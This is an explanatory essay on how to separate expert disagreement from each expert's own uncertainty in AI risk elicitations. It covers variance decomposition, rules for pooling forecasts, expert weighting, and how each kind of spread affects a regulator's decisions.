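# Expert disagreement and expert uncertainty in advice to policymakers on AI

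## Two kinds of spread in expert advice

Governments often need advice on matters that nobody can measure directly, such as how likely a dam is to fail or how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) will do over the next five years. One way to get it is expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts state their beliefs as numbers. The answers usually cover a wide range, both because each expert is unsure and because the experts disagree with one another. Since the 1980s, economists have separated uncertainty from disagreement in surveys of inflation forecasters. Some reports on AI also separate them, while others give a single average or one range that mixes the two.

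Suppose a regulator asks ten experts how likely it is that a new kind of AI system will cause a disaster within five years. In panel A, all ten say 10%. In panel B, nine say 1% and one says 91%. The average is 10% in both panels, so a briefing that gave only the average would read the same for either.

The two panels leave the regulator in different positions, though. The experts in panel A agree that the disaster is unlikely but possible. In panel B, nine experts think the regulator can largely ignore the disaster and the tenth expects it to happen, so either the nine or the one must have misjudged badly.

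Within-expert uncertainty is how unsure one expert is, as shown by the width of that expert's range or distribution. Someone who expects a cost of $40 million to $60 million is surer than someone who expects $10 million to $90 million. For an event that either happens or does not, an expert who gives a probability of 50% is as unsure as possible, and one who gives 1% or 99% is nearly certain. Between-expert disagreement is how far apart the experts' central answers are. A common measure is the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers.

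An elicitation has to collect both kinds of spread, because experts' best guesses for a cost or a date show how much they disagree but not how unsure each of them is. In the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives an interval and then states how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that it contains the true value. The experts discuss their reasons and estimate again, without having to reach agreement.

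Analysts often average the experts' probability distributions into a single pooled distribution. Drawing a value from it is like picking one expert at random and drawing from that expert's distribution. Some other pooling methods give a narrower distribution.

### The law of total variance

The spread of the pooled distribution divides exactly into the two kinds. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. (Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the original quantity.) According to the law of total variance:

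variance of the pool = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' central answers

In symbols, expert *i* has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², there are N experts, and M is the average of their means:

Var(pool) = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − M)²

For one expert, the average squared value is σᵢ² + μᵢ², so for the pool it is the average of σᵢ² + μᵢ² across the experts. Subtracting M² gives the variance of the pool. Since the average of μᵢ² minus M² is the variance of the means, the pool's variance is the average of σᵢ² plus the variance of the means. The sum is exact only if the central answers are means, not medians. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) follows Zarnowitz and Lambros, who used this split on economic forecasts in 1987.

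To apply it to the two panels, we can count a disaster as 1 and no disaster as 0. If an expert gives the disaster a probability of p, their forecast has mean p and variance p(1 − p). In panel A, each expert's variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The experts all give the same probability, so disagreement adds nothing and the total variance is 0.09.

In panel B, each of the nine has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the tenth has 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819. The average of these ten variances is 0.0171. Nine central answers lie 0.09 below the mean and one lies 0.81 above it, so their variance is (9 × 0.0081 + 0.6561) / 10 = 0.0729. The total is again 0.09, but disagreement now makes up 81% of it.

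The total variances had to match because the pooled distribution for a yes/no event depends only on a single probability, here 10%, which also determines the variance. The pooled figure alone is not enough to tell which panel it came from.

Uncertainty and disagreement are easier to tell apart when experts estimate a quantity that can take many values. Suppose two pairs of experts estimate what a year of mandatory outside testing would cost AI developers. The first pair is unsure, with means of $48 million and $52 million and a standard deviation of $10 million each. Their likely ranges (one standard deviation either side of the mean) are $38–58 million and $42–62 million, which mostly overlap. The experts in the second pair are each confident but disagree with each other. Their means are $40 million and $60 million, each with a standard deviation of $2 million, so their ranges are $38–42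 million and $58–62 million.

| Case | Average | Within-expert uncertainty | Between-expert disagreement | Variance of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Panel B | 10% | 0.0171 | 0.0729 | 0.09 |
| Unsure pair | $50 million | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| Divided pair | $50 million | 4 | 100 | 104 |

(Variances for the two pairs are in squared millions of dollars.)

"About $50 million, give or take $10 million" describes both pairs. It is a fair summary for the unsure pair but a misleading one for the divided pair, because both of the divided experts regard $50 million as practically impossible.

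A chart of the pooled distribution would show that the pair is divided, because it would have two humps with a gap between them. In larger panels the humps tend to merge. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (Kantor, 2019), a paper on collecting estimates of security risks, charts the combined answers of six invented experts. The chart has several peaks, but readers can't use it to tell apart two experts who both had a median of 60%, although one gave a range of 50% to 70% and the other 40% to 70%.

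Disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty can move separately in surveys. Every quarter the European Central Bank asks around 60 professional forecasters to assign probabilities to a range of possible inflation rates. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports that both kinds of spread grow as expected inflation rises above the bank's 2% target. As expected inflation falls further below the target, only disagreement grows, and each forecaster remains as confident as before. The effect is modest (about 0.11 of variance for each percentage point below the target), but anyone who tracked only the pooled variance would mistake it for growing uncertainty among individual forecasters.

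The split is exact only if all experts answer on the same scale. When their bins differ, Vansteenberghe notes, the averaged histogram comes out too wide, and the excess looks like disagreement. Averaging can also distort the histogram's shape. If two forecasters both see the larger risk on the high side but disagree about where the center is, their averaged histogram can lean towards the low side. The remedy is to calculate each statistic separately for each forecaster and then average the results.

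The spread in AI forecasts can also be split into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ask a standing panel of 339 experts for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecasts. They fit a distribution to each expert's answers and attribute about half of the total variation to each kind of spread. Because this result depends on assumptions about the tails, they also report two simpler ranges. On the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own range, from the median 25th percentile to the median 75th, was 9% to 28%. These ranges are nearly identical, so readers need the labels to know which one shows disagreement and which shows uncertainty.

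Writers sometimes confuse expert disagreement with expert uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of AI that would match people across most tasks, describes the variance between experts as a reflection of forecast uncertainty. Its example comes from the panel of Murphy and colleagues, who asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. That gap is disagreement, and it would be just as wide if every expert had thought about the question for years and would not change their estimate.

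Experts whose estimates are far from the group's may not give wider ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) checked this with estimates of how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. Some experts did give wider ranges when they were further from the group, but others seem to have been consistently too confident or not confident enough. An analyst therefore has to measure both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, rather than infer one from the other.

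### The confidence interval of the average

Reports on expert panels often print a 95% confidence interval next to the average. The interval indicates how much the average might have differed if the researchers had sampled other experts. It is easy to misread as the range of expert opinion or as how unsure the experts are. Researchers can calculate it from the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of experts, or estimate it by resampling. For example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, redrew its respondents at random 10,000 times to see how much the combined forecast changed.

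The confidence interval for panel A has no width because everyone gave the same answer, yet each expert is unsure whether the disaster will happen. If panel B grew to 1,000 experts, with 900 saying 1% and 100 saying 91%, they would disagree as much as before and be no more certain, but the interval would run only from about 8.3% to 11.7%. With 100,000 experts, it would run from 9.8% to 10.2%. A regulator might conclude that experts put the chance very close to 10%, though none of them does.

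Kantor retells an old joke in which 1,000 people are asked the size of the emperor's nose. The standard error of their average answer may be quite small even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

In both large AI panels, the confidence interval around the average is narrower than the spread of individual answers. Murphy and colleagues' experts gave, on average, a 23% chance that AI progress up to 2030 will best match a "rapid" scenario, with a confidence interval of 22.1% to 23.7%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 10% to 30%. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists on 24 kinds of risk. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average chance of a catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) was 21.5%, with an interval of 16.9%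 to 26.4%. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so an interval that wide means the individual answers had a standard deviation of between 14 and 31 percentage points. Saeri, Graham and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, but the interval beside the headline figure shows little of this disagreement.

The interval is useful for comparing groups. Members of the public gave the rapid scenario a 26% chance on average, with an interval of 25.5% to 26.4%. That interval does not overlap with the experts', so the difference between the two averages is probably not just due to chance in who answered.

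### Why experts differ

Experts may disagree because they have seen different evidence, hold different models of cause and effect, understand the question differently, or want different things. Research can help with only some of these differences.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments that AI optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and classified the premises at the root of their disagreements. In the debate on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparable), 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures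 to keep up, and on whether people could recover from a serious failure.

The percentages are rough because podcast guests are not a representative panel, and the reasons they give on air may not be the ones that persuaded them. Even so, disagreements about forecasts can shrink as events unfold and research can narrow disagreements about causes, while disputes about values or definitions need negotiation or clearer language. Values and definitions seem to play a larger part in the debate on AI companions, where speakers differ on what counts as a genuine relationship, although that sample was small.

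Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction within their own results. Disagreement about who is exposed to a risk is largely factual, and better data could in principle settle it, while disagreement about who should be responsible for addressing the risk is largely about values. Averaging is a doubtful way to resolve disagreement about values, since there is no true answer around which individual errors could cancel out. Some of the spread may also reflect the survey's wording more than different views about AI. The survey asked about a future with "pragmatic mitigations" and deliberately kept the description brief, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

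This doesn't prove that a regulator should treat panel A and panel B differently. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 billion. A $5 billion rule that prevents the disaster is then worth having, whichever panel supplied the 10% figure. A decision-maker eventually has to settle on some probability, and the average is a serious candidate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of researchers, notes that such different answers limit how many respondents can be close to the truth, but that averages of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate.

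The difference could matter to a regulator deciding on an AI rule if, for example, there is time to find out what the tenth expert in panel B knows, or thinks they know, before the rule has to be in place.

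## Statistical theory: what averaging experts gains and loses

A regulator who wants one probability from several experts needs a rule for combining their answers, and the common rules can give very different results. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster within five years at 10%, and an optimist puts it at 1%. The rules can differ in how much the combined estimate falls if the optimist says 0.1% instead. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses these numbers to compare two of the rules.

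### Four ways to combine two answers

The simplest rule is to take the mean of the experts' probabilities. If one expert puts the probability of a disaster at 1% and another at 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first expert's answer were 0.1% instead, the mean would fall only to 5.05%, although that expert would now think the disaster ten times less likely. Even an answer of zero would leave the mean at 5%.

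The median is the middle answer. With two experts it equals the mean, so we add a third who says 3%. The median is then 3% whether the optimist says 1% or 0.1%. This protects the result from careless or extreme answers, which are common. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, a study of more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts, found that people land far from the consensus more often than a normal (bell-shaped) curve implies. It proposes averaging the mean and the median as a compromise. But the median also discards the answer of a lone expert who knows something the others don't. In panel B, where nine experts said 1% and one said 91%, the median is 1%.

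The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, so 1% becomes 1 to 99 and 10% becomes 1 to 9. Multiplying the two gives 1/891, and the square root, used because there are two experts, is about 1/29.8, or a probability of 3.2%. If the optimist says 0.1% instead of 1%, the optimist's odds are 1 to 999 and the result falls by about two thirds, to 1.0%.

The last rule averages dates instead of probabilities. It needs a whole distribution from each expert, so assume that both think the risk is the same every year. The pessimist's 10% in five years then implies an even chance of disaster within about 33 years, and the optimist's 1% implies an even chance within about 345 years. The average of the two is 189 years. Repeating this at every level of probability, not only at 50%, gives a new distribution, in which the chance of a disaster within five years is 1.8%. If the optimist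 says 0.1%, it falls to 0.2%. Statisticians call this averaging quantiles. (A quantile is the value that a quantity has a given chance of staying below, so the median is the 50% quantile.)

| Rule | Answers of 1% and 10% | Answers of 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Median, with a third expert at 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Average of quantiles, constant yearly risk | 1.8% | 0.2% |

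So the same two experts, at 0.1% and 10%, can yield a combined estimate of 5% or one of 0.2%.

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds depends on how much one trusts extreme answers. An expert who has examined the system and found that it cannot do the dangerous thing may have good grounds for saying 0.1% rather than 1%, but the mean barely changes between the two. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean appealing for this reason, but recommends it only if the extreme answers should be taken at face value. An optimist who carelessly said one in a billion would pull the geometric mean down to about 0.001%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean when a reader is inclined to trust the experts but cannot tell which one to believe. If each expert is equally likely to have the right probability,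 the reader's own probability should be half of 1% plus half of 10%, which is 5.5%.

The mean of experts' dates can also be misleading. In a survey Adamczewski examines, AI researchers estimated how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The median also gives the same curve whether one takes it over probabilities or over dates.

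### Why calibrated experts give a miscalibrated average

The average of several experts' forecasts is usually not calibrated, even when each expert is calibrated, meaning right as often as they say they will be. Suppose two inspectors each examine a different half of a dam. Each half has a 50% chance of being in poor condition, independently of the other. The dam fails 90% of the time if both halves are poor, 50% of the time if one is, and 10% of the time if neither is. An inspector who finds a poor half doesn't know the state of the other, so they should estimate a 70% chance of failure, midway between 90% and 50%. An inspector who finds a sound half should estimate 30%. Both inspectors are calibrated, because 70% of the dams that either one rates at 70% fail, and 30% of those rated at 30% fail. But when both estimate 70%, their average is also 70%, while the dam fails 90% of the time.

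When both inspectors say 70%, however, both halves are poor and the dam fails 90% of the time, but the average is still 70%. When both say 30%, the dam fails only 10% of the time. Each inspector's estimate allows for not knowing the condition of the other half, and averaging keeps both allowances even though both halves have been inspected. The median and the geometric mean of odds have the same problem, since they also give 70% when both inspectors say 70%.

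Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that, for yes/no events, any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is miscalibrated. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to quantities, such as costs, and showed that the pooled distribution is too wide.

The proof uses the percentile at which the true value falls in each expert's distribution. Over many questions, a calibrated expert's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The true value's percentile in the pooled distribution is the average of its percentiles in the experts' distributions, and this average varies less than the individual percentiles unless they are perfectly correlated. True values therefore fall near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, because it is too wide.

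*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calculates the excess variance of the pooled distribution, also called the linear pool, in an example with three calibrated forecasters. Each forecaster has an average variance of 3.5, and their disagreement raises the variance of the pool to about 4.2. The average forecast has an expected squared error of only about 2.8, because the forecasters know different things and some of their errors cancel. Pooling adds this disagreement to the uncertainty, although in this example it is a sign that the panel has more information than any one member. Averaging quantiles gives a variance of 3.5, which is closer to 2.8 but still too high.

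In practice this fault is often useful. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that real forecasts are frequently too narrow, so a rule that widens them can bring the result closer to the truth. But a pool of overconfident experts who hold similar views may stay overconfident, because there is little disagreement to widen it, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Statisticians have also devised pools that narrow or widen the average to fit the forecasters' record, but these can be used only where such a record exists. Most applications still use the plain linear pool, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

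### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that averaging experts' probabilities and averaging their quantiles always give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. They argue that the average of quantiles can be the better forecast even when the average of probabilities is already too narrow, and they tested this on forecasts of US growth and inflation.

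Averaging experts' quantiles hides how much they disagree. The divided pair from the previous section put the cost of outside testing at $40 million and $60 million. Averaging their quantiles gives a distribution with a single peak at $50 million and a standard deviation of $2 million, compared with about $10 million for the pooled distribution. The averaged distribution is as narrow as either expert's, but it is centered on a value that neither believes. It would be exactly the same if their estimates had been $10 million and $90 million.

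Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the width of the quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts are. He also tested the quantile average on 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. A standard statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the quantile average was accurate in 28 studies, and rejected the same hypothesis for the equally weighted pool in 2.

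These results are compatible. If forecasters are well calibrated and know different things, the pooled distribution is too wide, and a rule that produces a narrower one helps. If they are overconfident, that rule keeps their overconfidence and removes the disagreement that might have revealed it. Cooke's panels, on subjects from volcanoes to food safety, were mostly overconfident, and about three quarters of the experts failed the same test individually.

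Government forecasters have used both methods or something close to them. Funk's *Combining forecasts*, which the UK government published, describes fitting a distribution to each forecast and pooling the distributions with equal weights. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts of the epidemic in the United States, adopted quantile averaging. Readers of either combined forecast would need to know the method to tell whether the width of its interval included disagreement.

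### The case for pooling

The strongest argument for averaging is a piece of algebra. For any set of forecasts and any outcome y,

average squared error of the experts = squared error of their average + variance of their answers

or, with xᵢ for the forecast of expert *i* and M for the mean of the N forecasts,

(1/N) Σ (xᵢ − y)² = (M − y)² + (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − M)²

The last term can't be negative, so the average forecast always does at least as well as the experts do on average. Suppose two experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and 10%, and there is no disaster. Their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.01, which average 0.00505. The squared error of their average forecast, 5.5%, is 0.003025, which is lower by 0.002025. If the disaster happens, all the errors are far larger, but the average forecast is still ahead by 0.002025. The more the experts disagree, the bigger the gain over picking one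 of them at random. A regulator who can't tell which expert is better has good reason to use the average, even though it will usually do worse than the best expert.

Measured by absolute error, averaging gains nothing when every expert errs in the same direction. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 698 experts on 40 panels and found that the average of their best guesses was barely more accurate than a randomly chosen expert. Some guesses were wrong by factors of thousands or more, and a few errors that large dominate an average. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026), adding experts made averages of best guesses worse, but larger and more diverse panels were more accurate when experts gave full probability distributions.

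Collecting each expert's uncertainty is useful even if the regulator only wants a single number. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was quite close to 200. Across 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times as large as the error from taking the median of the pooled distribution.

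### Weighting experts by their score on test questions

Equal weights make sense if experts are equally good or if nobody can tell who is better. Cooke's method, the Classical Model, weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. Experts answer these along with the questions of real interest, giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each. If an expert's percentiles are right, about 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. The expert's accuracy score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the percentiles were right. Since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges, a second score rewards narrow ones, and the weights are based on both scores.

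Cooke and colleagues tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They calculated weights from 80% of the test questions in each study, scored the weighted combination on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for the different splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that many wins would be about 1 in 5 million. The performance-weighted combinations were slightly less accurate on the held-out questions than the equally weighted ones, but considerably narrower.

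The paper also tests whether the differences between experts were just luck. It shuffles the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differ only by chance. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies.

This is good evidence that some experts judge their own uncertainty better than others and that test questions can identify them, but it is weaker evidence for any particular set of weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100 percent, depending on which questions were used.

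*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarizes another dispute, about what the test questions measure. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that the questions mostly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so someone who is well calibrated but knows little about the subject could outrank a specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration on the test questions fails to carry over to the real ones.

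The reply is more convincing for a quantity such as next year's Salmonella count than for a disaster that has never happened. Rae and Alexander conclude that expertise is weakest where there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well, and an AI catastrophe comes close to fitting that description. Five years without a disaster would also do little to settle who was right, because it would favor an expert who said 0.1% over one who said 10% by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. Ten such periods would favor the optimist by a factor of less than three. The validation studies are therefore a reason to test experts on related questions, but they can't show that the weighted average is right about the catastrophe.

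### When disagreement can stand in for uncertainty

Many surveys ask experts only for a best guess, and analysts use the spread of the guesses to measure uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) tested this practice in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, using a survey that asked US economic forecasters for both best guesses and probability distributions for inflation and national output. The spread of the best guesses was generally smaller than the uncertainty the forecasters reported, especially for near-term forecasts.

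Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain what is missing. A forecaster's error has a part that is the forecaster's own, such as a misread statistic, and a part that comes from shocks that hit everybody, such as a sudden jump in oil prices. Because the shock moves the outcome away from all the forecasts at once, it adds nothing to the distance between them. That gives

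uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shocks common to all

Suppose forecasters' answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and common shocks have one of 1.5 points. The uncertainty is then the square root of 0.09 + 2.25, or about 1.5 points, five times what the disagreement suggests. (This is a different sum from the one in the law of total variance, because here a forecaster's uncertainty already includes the error that makes forecasters differ.)

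Disagreement is a reasonable proxy for uncertainty when common shocks are small, as in a stable economy. The length of the forecast also matters, according to Lahiri and Sheng. Zarnowitz and Lambros found a larger gap between disagreement and uncertainty at short horizons, although one would expect the proxy to be worse at long horizons, where more shocks can arrive. Perhaps forecasters who have the same recent data make similar forecasts while remaining aware of what could still go wrong. For AI, a new training method that nobody on a panel foresaw would be a common shock. A panel could agree closely on when AI will reach some level of ability and still have good reason to be very unsure.

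Medical diagnosis offers some evidence that disagreement among experts is a useful proxy for their individual uncertainty. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, used data on 102 radiologists who rated up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed about one diagnosis in five. In a similar dataset of 13 physicians and 300 images of the lower spine, the typical physician changed about one in eight. The more the experts disagreed about an image, the less confident each was and the more likely to reverse the diagnosis later, although none knew what the others had said.

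Their explanation is that experts sample a handful of clues from each image and choose the diagnosis that most of those clues support. When the clues conflict, different experts draw different samples, and so does the same expert on a second look. If a share P of experts get an image right, then under this model an expert who sees it twice has a 2P(1 − P) chance of giving two different diagnoses. That chance is 50% when experts split evenly and about 10% when 95% of them agree.

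In this study, disagreement and uncertainty go together because the experts use the same clues in roughly the same way. Experts on AI may start from different theories of how the technology develops, so each can be consistent and sure while the panel disagrees. The study also compares images rather than experts, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that, in estimates of AI's help to ransomware criminals, the experts furthest from the group did not always give the widest ranges.

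On some mammograms, most of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis. When that majority was large, the radiologists were as confident and consistent as on images that most of them diagnosed correctly.

### Experts who have read the same papers

Experts can agree because separate lines of evidence point the same way or because they have all read the same thing. Their answers alone may not show which. Suppose everyone knows that a certain kind of system causes a disaster 1% of the time. Two experts each assess a new system of that kind, and each raises the estimate to 10%. Each has moved the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If they relied on independent tests, a regulator should apply both factors, which gives odds of 121:99, or a probability of 55%. If they relied on the same test report, the regulator should apply the factor only once, which gives 10%.

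In each case, both experts say 10%, so every average in the table above gives 10%. To do better, a rule has to allow for what the experts have in common. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) develops a family of such rules, which take into account the base rate that the experts and the decision-maker all know.

Cooke (2025) notes that members of real expert panels often have similar training, follow the same literature and know one another. To measure how closely their errors were related, Cooke found the percentile at which each true value fell in each expert's distribution. The average correlation between experts' percentiles was 0.39, so when one expert guessed too low, the others tended to as well.

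A correlation of that size puts a low ceiling on what a bigger panel can add. If N equally good experts have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0.39, a panel of 11 is equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts and a panel of 1,000 to about 2.6. These figures are only illustrative, because Cooke measured the correlation between percentiles rather than between errors in the original units. Still, they show that a bigger panel narrows the confidence interval around its mean without reducing the error that the experts share.

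In Cooke's data, too, panels whose members agreed more did not reliably perform better. Members whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be the more accurate members of accurate panels, but the less accurate members of inaccurate ones. A regulator would therefore have to know whether a panel was accurate before learning anything from its agreement.

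In theory, the best solution is to combine the experts' information instead of their forecasts, as if one person had read everything and run every test. According to Gneiting and Ranjan, this is rarely possible because there is too much data, companies keep some of it confidential, and experts often can't say exactly what their intuitions are based on.

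## Decision theory: how the two kinds of spread change a regulator's choice

After combining the experts' answers, a regulator still has to decide what to do. In panel A, ten experts all put the chance of a disaster at 10%, and in panel B, nine say 1% and one says 91%. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion, and a safety rule would cost $4 billion and halve the chance of disaster. The regulator can adopt the rule, reject it, or try to find out more first.

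### What it is worth to find out who is right

Without the rule, the expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10. With it, the regulator loses 4 for certain and still has a 5% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 9. Adopting the rule now therefore reduces the expected loss by 1 under either panel. The rule reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of disaster is above 8%.

Suppose a study could reveal which expert is right, and the regulator thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right. In panel A the study is useless, because all the experts say the same thing. In panel B there is a 90% chance the study shows that the nine are right, and the regulator then rejects the rule and expects to lose 1. There is a 10% chance it shows that the tenth is right, and the regulator then adopts the rule and expects to lose 4 + 45.5 = 49.5. The expected loss with the study is therefore 0.9 ×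 1 + 0.1 × 49.5 = 5.85, which is 3.15 less than the expected loss from adopting the rule now. This reduction is the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a question is answered first.

| Choice | Expected loss, panel A | Expected loss, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 10 |
| Rule now | 9 | 9 |
| Learn who is right, then choose | 9 | 5.85 |

The gain comes from avoiding a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. If the nine are right, the regulator saves 4 and gives up protection worth only 0.5.

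Real studies make mistakes, so 3.15 is the most a study could be worth. A study that was right 80% of the time would be worth about 1.7. One that was right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because the regulator would adopt the rule whatever the result.

Research can also be valuable in panel A, if it is about the AI system instead of the experts. Suppose all ten experts say 10% because each thinks one such system in ten has a hidden flaw that makes a disaster certain. A test that always finds the flaw would let the regulator adopt the rule only when needed, and the expected loss would fall from 9 to 5.4. But if the 10% reflects events that nobody can foresee, such as whether a particular criminal gets hold of the system, no test today would help. So to judge the value of research, a regulator needs to know why each expert is unsure, as well as how far apart their estimates are.

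### When only the average matters

For a single choice with nothing left to learn, the split between disagreement and uncertainty makes no difference to a regulator who follows expected utility theory. Such a regulator multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. If the chance of disaster is p, the expected loss with the rule is 4 + 50p. This is a straight line, so the average of the ten experts' expected losses equals the expected loss at their average probability. A dread of disasters doesn't change this, since the regulator can include it by setting the loss from a disaster higher than 100.

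This is a serious objection to reporting the split at all. If a company will launch a system on Monday and no study can finish by then, a regulator who treats the panels differently has to explain why the same chance of the same loss deserves different responses. But many regulatory choices leave time for a study.

Regulators can often learn more later, so their best choice now depends partly on whether they can undo it. Suppose the study takes one year of the five, the risk is the same each year, and the rule costs 0.8 a year. In panel B, a regulator who adopts the rule now and repeals it if the nine turn out to be right has an expected loss of 6.48. Waiting for the study gives 6.68, so acting now is slightly better. If companies must instead pay the whole 4 at the start and can't get it back, acting now gives 9 and waiting gives 6.76. In panel A, waiting raises the loss from 9 to 9.2 if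 the cost is spread out, and to 10 if companies pay it all at the start.

The split also matters when a regulator makes the same choice repeatedly. Suppose companies launch ten similar systems without a rule, and the same expert is right about all of them. Both panels imply one disaster on average. The chance of at least one is 65% in panel A and only 19% in panel B, but if panel B's tenth expert is right, about nine of the ten systems cause a disaster. The first launch is also much more informative in panel B. If it goes well, the chance that the tenth expert is right falls from 10% to 1%, and the regulator's estimate for the next system falls from 10% to 1.9%, too low to justify the rule. In panel A the estimate stays at 10%. The regulator learns this fast in panel B only because the tenth expert's estimate of 91% is so extreme. In the earlier example, where the estimates were 0.1% and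 10%, five safe years did little to show which expert was right.

Some decisions depend on a threshold. If a law lets the regulator act only when most experts put the risk above 5%, the regulator can act in panel A but not in panel B. Thresholds can also apply to costs. For both the unsure pair and the divided pair, the pooled estimate of the cost of outside testing averages about $50 million, with a standard deviation of about $10 million. If each expert's distribution is bell-shaped, the chance of exceeding a $55 million budget is 31% for the unsure pair and 50% for the divided pair. With a $70 million budget, it is about 2% for the unsure pair and practically zero for the divided pair. The regulator could work out these chances from the full pooled distribution, but not from its average and standard deviation alone.

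### Methods that do not need a single probability

Some decision theorists deny that the regulator should reduce the panel's estimates to one probability. Their best-known example is Daniel Ellsberg's, from 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. People who choose this way are averse to ambiguity, which means not knowing which of several probability distributions is right.

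The economists Millner, Dietz and Heal note in *Ambiguity and climate policy* that people often stick to these choices even after someone points out the conflict with expected utility, though they often change their minds about other violations of the theory. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual basis for expected utility with personal probabilities, thought the theory applied only to "small worlds" in which a person can foresee every contingency.

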